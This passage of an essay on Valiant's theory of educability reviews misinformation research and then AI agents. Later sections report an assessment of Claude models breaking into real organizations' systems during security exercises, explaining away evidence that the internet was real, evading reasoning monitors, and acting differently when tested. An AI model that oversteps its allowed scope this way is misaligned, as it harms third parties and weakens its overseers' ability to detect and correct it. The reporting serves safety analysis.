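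When most news is true, the extra doubt would lead people to reject more additional true reports than false ones. Among 1,000 reports of which 40 are false, they would reject 6 more false reports and 144 more true ones.

In *Helping people spot misinformation*, the psychologist Tom Stafford describes how this distinction cast doubt on inoculation. In 2023 Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed studies by the method's proponents and found that inoculation had made people more sceptical of news in general, but no better at telling true stories from false ones. Hoes and colleagues collected new data and reached a similar conclusion in 2024.

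The proponents replied with a larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which combined 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Both games and videos improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable news, without making them more sceptical or credulous overall. Stafford finds this fairly convincing but points out that all the experiments came from one extended research group. If the group's false headlines were unrealistically easy to recognize, for example, all 33 experiments could share the same flaw.

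*Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* pooled 42 studies. Inoculation lowered people's ratings of the credibility of misinformation by 0.36 standard deviations and raised their ratings of accurate information by 0.20. The average inoculated person doubted misinformation more than about 64% of untrained people did, compared with 50% if the training had no effect. Inoculation had no significant effect on people's willingness to share misinformation.

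### Teaching the playbook

In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) came closer to what Valiant proposes by teaching people which techniques real misinformation uses. They analysed 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages and sorted their methods of persuasion into 13 groups. Appeals to authority and to emotion each appeared in about 65% of the claims.

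They then randomly assigned 749 American adults to different briefings or to none. The full briefing explained the 13 groups, let people practise on three claims, and reminded them that a persuasive technique does not prove a claim false. All participants then rated how believable 20 new claims were on a seven-point scale. Compared with no briefing, the full briefing widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points, or 0.15 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. On a secondary measure, the chance that someone would rank a true claim above a false one rose from 76% to 80%, which was only just significant.

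The briefing widened the gap by 0.42 points for claims on unfamiliar topics but hardly changed it for claims on familiar ones. Belief in true claims stayed the same, so people had not simply become more suspicious. The result for unfamiliar topics is the most encouraging for Valiant, because people are least able to check those claims against what they know. Yet few participants seem to have used the lesson consciously. When they explained their ratings of false claims, they named one of the techniques only 4.1% of the time, compared with 1.3% among people who had received no briefing.

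A trial on climate change found an even narrower benefit. In an exploratory analysis, *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* found that an inoculation about accuracy improved people's recognition of false statements in favour of delaying climate action by 0.11 standard deviations. It did not affect how they judged true statements for delay, or true or false statements supporting action.

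It is also unclear how long such benefits last. Guo and colleagues measured them immediately after the briefing. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) tested a different method, conversation with a chatbot, and found that it reduced belief in misinformation but built no lasting skill at telling true from false. Valiant's recommendation has not had a fair test, though. The Nazis indoctrinated children for years, and the effects lasted for decades, so a single session is a poor guide to what years of lessons about propaganda might do.

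### Trusting the right people

In *What should educators do about bad beliefs?*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2026) doubts that lessons in critical thinking achieve much. He defines a bad belief as one that contradicts overwhelming and widely known evidence, such as the belief that vaccines cause autism. He thinks most people who hold such beliefs are broadly rational, and that fewer people hold the strangest ones than surveys suggest.

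Levy and his colleagues asked 1,044 Australians about six conspiracy theories from earlier research and one they made up, in which the Canadian army is breeding giant, super-intelligent raccoons to invade nearby countries. People who endorsed the raccoon theory also endorsed an average of 4.08 of the other six, compared with 0.50 among those who rejected it. More than half of the raccoon group agreed both that the coronavirus was a myth and that 5G phone networks were spreading it. Levy argues that many of them were probably not answering sincerely, since people gullible enough to believe anything would have trouble getting through daily life.

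Levy argues that people who sincerely hold false beliefs have mostly trusted the wrong sources, for the same kinds of reasons that lead others to trust the right ones. A critical-thinking course can't do much about this, because people can easily check simple claims without it and still can't check difficult ones alone after taking it. This is very close to Valiant's view that learners can't verify most claims, but Levy draws a different practical conclusion. He wants teachers to help students choose beliefs better by explaining why experts deserve trust when they report what a discipline has settled through criticism. He would also have them teach that real scientists make mistakes and have mixed motives, so that students don't lose faith in science when they discover this later.

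Levy also recommends that students argue in groups. Only about 10% of people solve a well-known logic puzzle alone, but about 70% succeed in groups. There is some evidence that practice in group argument has lasting effects on how people reason alone, although Levy concedes that they are fairly small.

Levy warns that calling believers irrational or stupid is false and counterproductive. Valiant could reply that he wants to teach people about a weakness everyone shares, including teachers. The greater danger is that students will apply the lesson too broadly. A student who concluded from the history of propaganda that no source deserves trust would be making the same mistake as the reader who starts rejecting 35 true headlines out of 100. Levy thinks distrust of reliable authorities is already a large part of the problem.

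Levy's advice works only where the institutions that look reliable are reliable. A German child in 1938 had a qualified teacher, whose lessons about race matched what the government said and often what the neighbours said. Trusting that teacher was reasonable by most of the tests Levy recommends, and a child could hardly have noticed that open criticism of the doctrine had stopped. Levy accepts that the main remedies are social and political and lie largely outside the classroom. The German surveys give this some support. People born in the 1940s, who started school after the regime had fallen, were less than half as likely to be committed anti-Semites as those born in the 1930s, although much else about the country had changed.

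## AI systems: misinformation and machines that must choose what to believe

Valiant wants lessons about propaganda because he thinks the problem lies more in people than in technology. On Mindscape he said that today's flood of information may make this human weakness more dangerous, but that deepfakes are only new tricks and older methods could have fooled us too. His essay on education mentions traditional propaganda alongside "deepfake digital means" and says digital communication has made the onslaught of propaganda too easy. On this view, people would still fall for rumours, forged letters and persuasive speeches even if every deepfake could be detected.

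That is true of rumours and speeches, but it understates what a fake video changes. Valiant's best argument for the weakness is that people cannot check distant events. Film and sound recordings used to partly solve this problem, because they let people almost witness the event. Once anyone can make a convincing fake, people lose one of their few checks on distant events, and a politician caught on a genuine recording can call it fake. Technical methods for tracing a recording's origin therefore matter more than Valiant's remarks suggest.

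### AI-made campaign ads

In the 2026 midterm elections, American campaigns used AI-made ads on a large scale for the first time. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reports that this spending was more than 3,000 times the 2024 total, and that Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads. The ratio is so high partly because the 2024 total was at most about $62,000.

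By 11 October, researchers had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% of them did not disclose it, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. A label would have helped viewers with belief choice by telling them something about the source, but it would not have told them whether the ad's claims were true. The count in Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) covers any ad "generated or enhanced" with AI. That includes an ad with an AI-generated crowd scene behind an accurate claim about a voting record, but not an ad that misleads by editing a real clip without AI.

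Figures for campaign spending on ads don't measure what people came to believe, and audience figures are only a little better. PolitiFact reported that a set of AI-made ads about the Texas Senate race had drawn roughly 1.4 million impressions on Facebook by 22 June. An impression is one appearance on one screen, so this could mean 1.4 million people who saw an ad once or 140,000 who saw it ten times. Some viewers will have ignored the ad or already agreed with it, and others may have turned against its sponsor. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* cites growing evidence that such ads backfire, and mentions the criticism Andrew Cuomo drew for AI-made ads about Zohran Mamdani in New York's mayoral race.

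To find out whether the ads changed beliefs, researchers would have to show them to randomly chosen voters and later question both those voters and a comparison group. The chatbot experiments were similar, but their participants had agreed to several minutes of conversation, which is very different from half-watching an ad.

Legal protection is also limited. Texas bans political deepfakes only in the 30 days before an election, and Zelly Martin, a communication researcher at the University of Tampa, told PolitiFact that much of the damage would come earlier. Before then, voters depend on their own judgement, as Valiant would expect.

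### Who would teach an educable machine?

Valiant told the Harvard Gazette that machines can be made educable too, and that people will ultimately be unable to claim they are fundamentally different from machines. An educable machine could act on a theory as soon as it was told it, so false theories would endanger it as they endanger people. In *The Parameters of Educability*, Valiant writes that any standalone machine, meaning one that must decide for itself which outside information may change its behaviour, would need a carefully designed policy for choosing what to believe. Even a machine that learned only from examples would need such a policy if nobody screened the examples, because it would have to decide which were genuine.

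Valiant doubts that any single policy for choosing what to believe is best everywhere. An office assistant program might do well to accept whatever its colleagues' documents say, but if it treated e-mail from strangers the same way, it would soon be following a fraudster's instructions. A policy strict enough for those e-mails would make it query every memo from a colleague.

Somebody would also have to decide what to teach the machine. Valiant pointed out on Remarkable People that training text can give a language model a political leaning, so people already disagree about what the ideal model would be. With educable machines "the problems pile up", because their makers must also choose which beliefs to tell them. People have not settled this question for their own children, and building a machine with human capacities would not settle it. Valiant told Carroll that it is very easy to educate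 machines, like humans, to do unwanted things.

A machine need not have the weakness to the same degree. It could compare a hundred documents in the time a person takes to read one. That would still be mostly belief choice, because the documents are other people's testimony and a machine, like a student, cannot observe the last century directly. But a program connected to a computer network can often check claims about that network directly.

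### What has changed since 2024

In 2024 Valiant told Kawasaki that ChatGPT learned from examples, which is one of the three things educability requires. He said it predicted text syllable by syllable and had no information about the previous day's news. He told Carroll that language models quite likely had no further capability, such as reasoning. That December he described AI systems as "generally not standalone", because human trainers choose the examples the systems learn from.

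This is a poor description of the agents of 2025 and 2026, which are language models connected to tools to carry out long tasks. An agent can immediately apply a rule it reads in its instructions, which is at least a rough form of learning from instruction. It can also look up yesterday's news and chain many steps together, and AI systems have now proved Valiant's own conjecture about algebraic computation. Companies still curate the training data, but nobody curates all the web pages and files that an agent reads while it works, so in use it is much closer to a standalone system. However, an agent usually loses what it picked up in a session unless its software saves notes, whereas a person can combine two lessons learned decades apart.

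Valiant's own account has also changed. In *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models* (May 2026), he counts "chain-of-thought" reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, as a form of chaining. He notes that most recent models, like most people, can say whether Aristotle owned a coffee machine. Since neither has studied examples of which appliances Greek philosophers owned, he presumes that both combine rules they learned separately. His main complaint now is that, although the principles of machine learning justify trusting a model to write smooth prose, nothing comparable justifies trusting the content.

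Valiant proposes to mark the relationships in a text before a model learns from it. In "Bob insulted Joe", a program would tag Bob as the person insulting and Joe as the target. If the text also said that Sue likes Joe, the tags could make it easier for the model to learn a rule predicting that Sue will take revenge on Bob. The proposal is based on his error-tolerant form of chaining, which guarantees a minimum reliability for conclusions drawn from reliable rules, provided that new situations resemble the training data. He says the scheme still needs experiments.

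If it works, machines will reason more reliably from what they read, but they will be no better at deciding whether to believe it. They will learn the rules that hold in the world their training text describes, even if a consistent liar wrote that text.

### A model that explained away the evidence

A false statement from a trusted source caused problems in several of Anthropic's security exercises. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems. In each exercise, the model was told to retrieve a secret from a fictional target in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error gave the models internet access.

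The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which took nearly 1,900 actions and kept describing the real internet as a simulation. It wrote that a website's defences smelled "like the REAL internet", but one step later it was again fairly confident that everything was simulated. When real security companies reacted to its actions, it treated them as scripted actors in the exercise.

Anthropic later showed the result of each action, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies labelled 79% of the results as evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly done so for about 1%. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the copies were answering a direct question and had not read the false instruction, which gives an agent good reason to expect a simulation at first.

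But the expectation should weaken as evidence accumulates. Suppose an agent starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each observation is twice as likely on the real internet. If the observations are independent, ten of them bring the odds to about even, and twenty make them about 1,000 to 1 in favour of reality. The model had hundreds of observations. The calculation fails only if the agent supposes that the simulation is good enough to produce every one of them, because each observation is then equally likely either way and can't change the odds. Mythos 5 did something like this when it responded to real web addresses by calling its surroundings "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment".

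The model's doubts seem to have faded as it worked. Anthropic paused copies of the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to a harmful plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged the possibility. By the time it carried out the plan, almost none did. The figure then jumped to about 40% after the software condensed the record of the model's earlier work to make room for more. Valiant writes that the designer of an educable machine must choose the rules for managing its Mind's Eye. The jump suggests that those rules can affect what a machine accepts as true, though one run is not enough to prove it.

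Valiant's theory explains well how the error began. The model accepted a claim from a source it had reason to trust, then judged new evidence by how well it fitted that claim. But the theory explains less about why the error lasted. The fresh copies showed that the model could evaluate the evidence, and it could have systematically tested whether the internet was real, but it never did.

False belief is also only part of the explanation for what the model did. When Anthropic re-ran one decision with stronger signs of a real system, the share of runs in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. An explicit statement that the system was on the public internet did stop it from continuing by the same route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to carry on. A machine that thinks there is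 a 5% chance of harming strangers should usually stop, even if it correctly believes that harm is unlikely. So designers would need to give it a policy for acting under doubt as well as one for choosing what to believe.

Another model in the incidents, an unreleased research system, did test whether the internet was real, but wrongly concluded that it was inside a complete replica. When Anthropic re-ran the case and told the model it could abandon a broken task without penalty, it abandoned the task in every run, within four turns of finding that its target had gone offline. Some of the bias therefore seems to have come from the model having no permitted way to stop.

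The false belief could also have spread to automated monitors. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic had also been too trusting. In its first account, in July, it said the attacks happened because the models sincerely believed they were in a simulation. It now says it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models said.

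### Control

When Kawasaki asked whether mankind or AI was the greater threat to human survival, Valiant answered, "Mankind." He accepts that people may misuse AI or have accidents with it, as they may with chemistry or nuclear weapons, but he calls the fear that machines will take over misplaced. He told Carroll that arguments for a takeover usually rest on "some sort of mysticism" about a superintelligence nobody understands, and that machines will instead learn, reason and take in theories by processes we do understand. He also distinguishes what machines can do from what we let them control, and told Kawasaki that it would be absurd to give control to a machine without being sure what it would do to us. He said in the Harvard Gazette that computers will take over "only if we allow it to happen".

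However, people are already delegating control, one task at a time, to systems whose makers cannot fully predict them. Anthropic's models worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run in these exercises. The company's audits before release had given no warning of such serious misbehaviour, and its later investigation found no single root cause. People can understand how a machine learns without knowing what it has learned. Valiant's own theory supports this objection. He explained on Mindscape that PAC learning guarantees good predictions on average but very little about any single case, and concluded that people should be very careful about using AI where safety is critical.

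Valiant compares AI to new drugs, which companies test thoroughly because nobody can predict their effects. Unlike a drug, whose chemistry is the same inside and outside a trial, a model may behave differently if it thinks it is being tested. In a simulated re-creation of a case involving Mythos 5, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. When the newer models repeated the harmful behaviour, they always stated first that their environment was simulated, which this time was true. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the improvement means for real systems.

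The incidents still look more like the accidents Valiant expects than the takeover he dismisses. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks, no coordination between agents and no attempts to hide evidence. It believes properly isolating the exercises would have prevented all four incidents.

Valiant made his remarks about takeover in 2024. In 2025 he repeated on the unSILOed podcast that people absorb information better than they evaluate it. His 2026 paper on language models covers reliability and energy use but not takeover. The paper makes his earlier reassurance harder to accept, because without a principled basis for trusting what a system writes, it is difficult to be confident about what it will do.

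His theory of human weakness also makes "only if we allow it" less comforting. The managers, officials and voters who decide how much to delegate are themselves educable people who struggle to check what they hear. Valiant suggested to Carroll that our standards may be low, since we are impressed by anyone who speaks smoothly and can put five coherent sentences together. People who apply that standard to a machine could give it control because it writes fluently.
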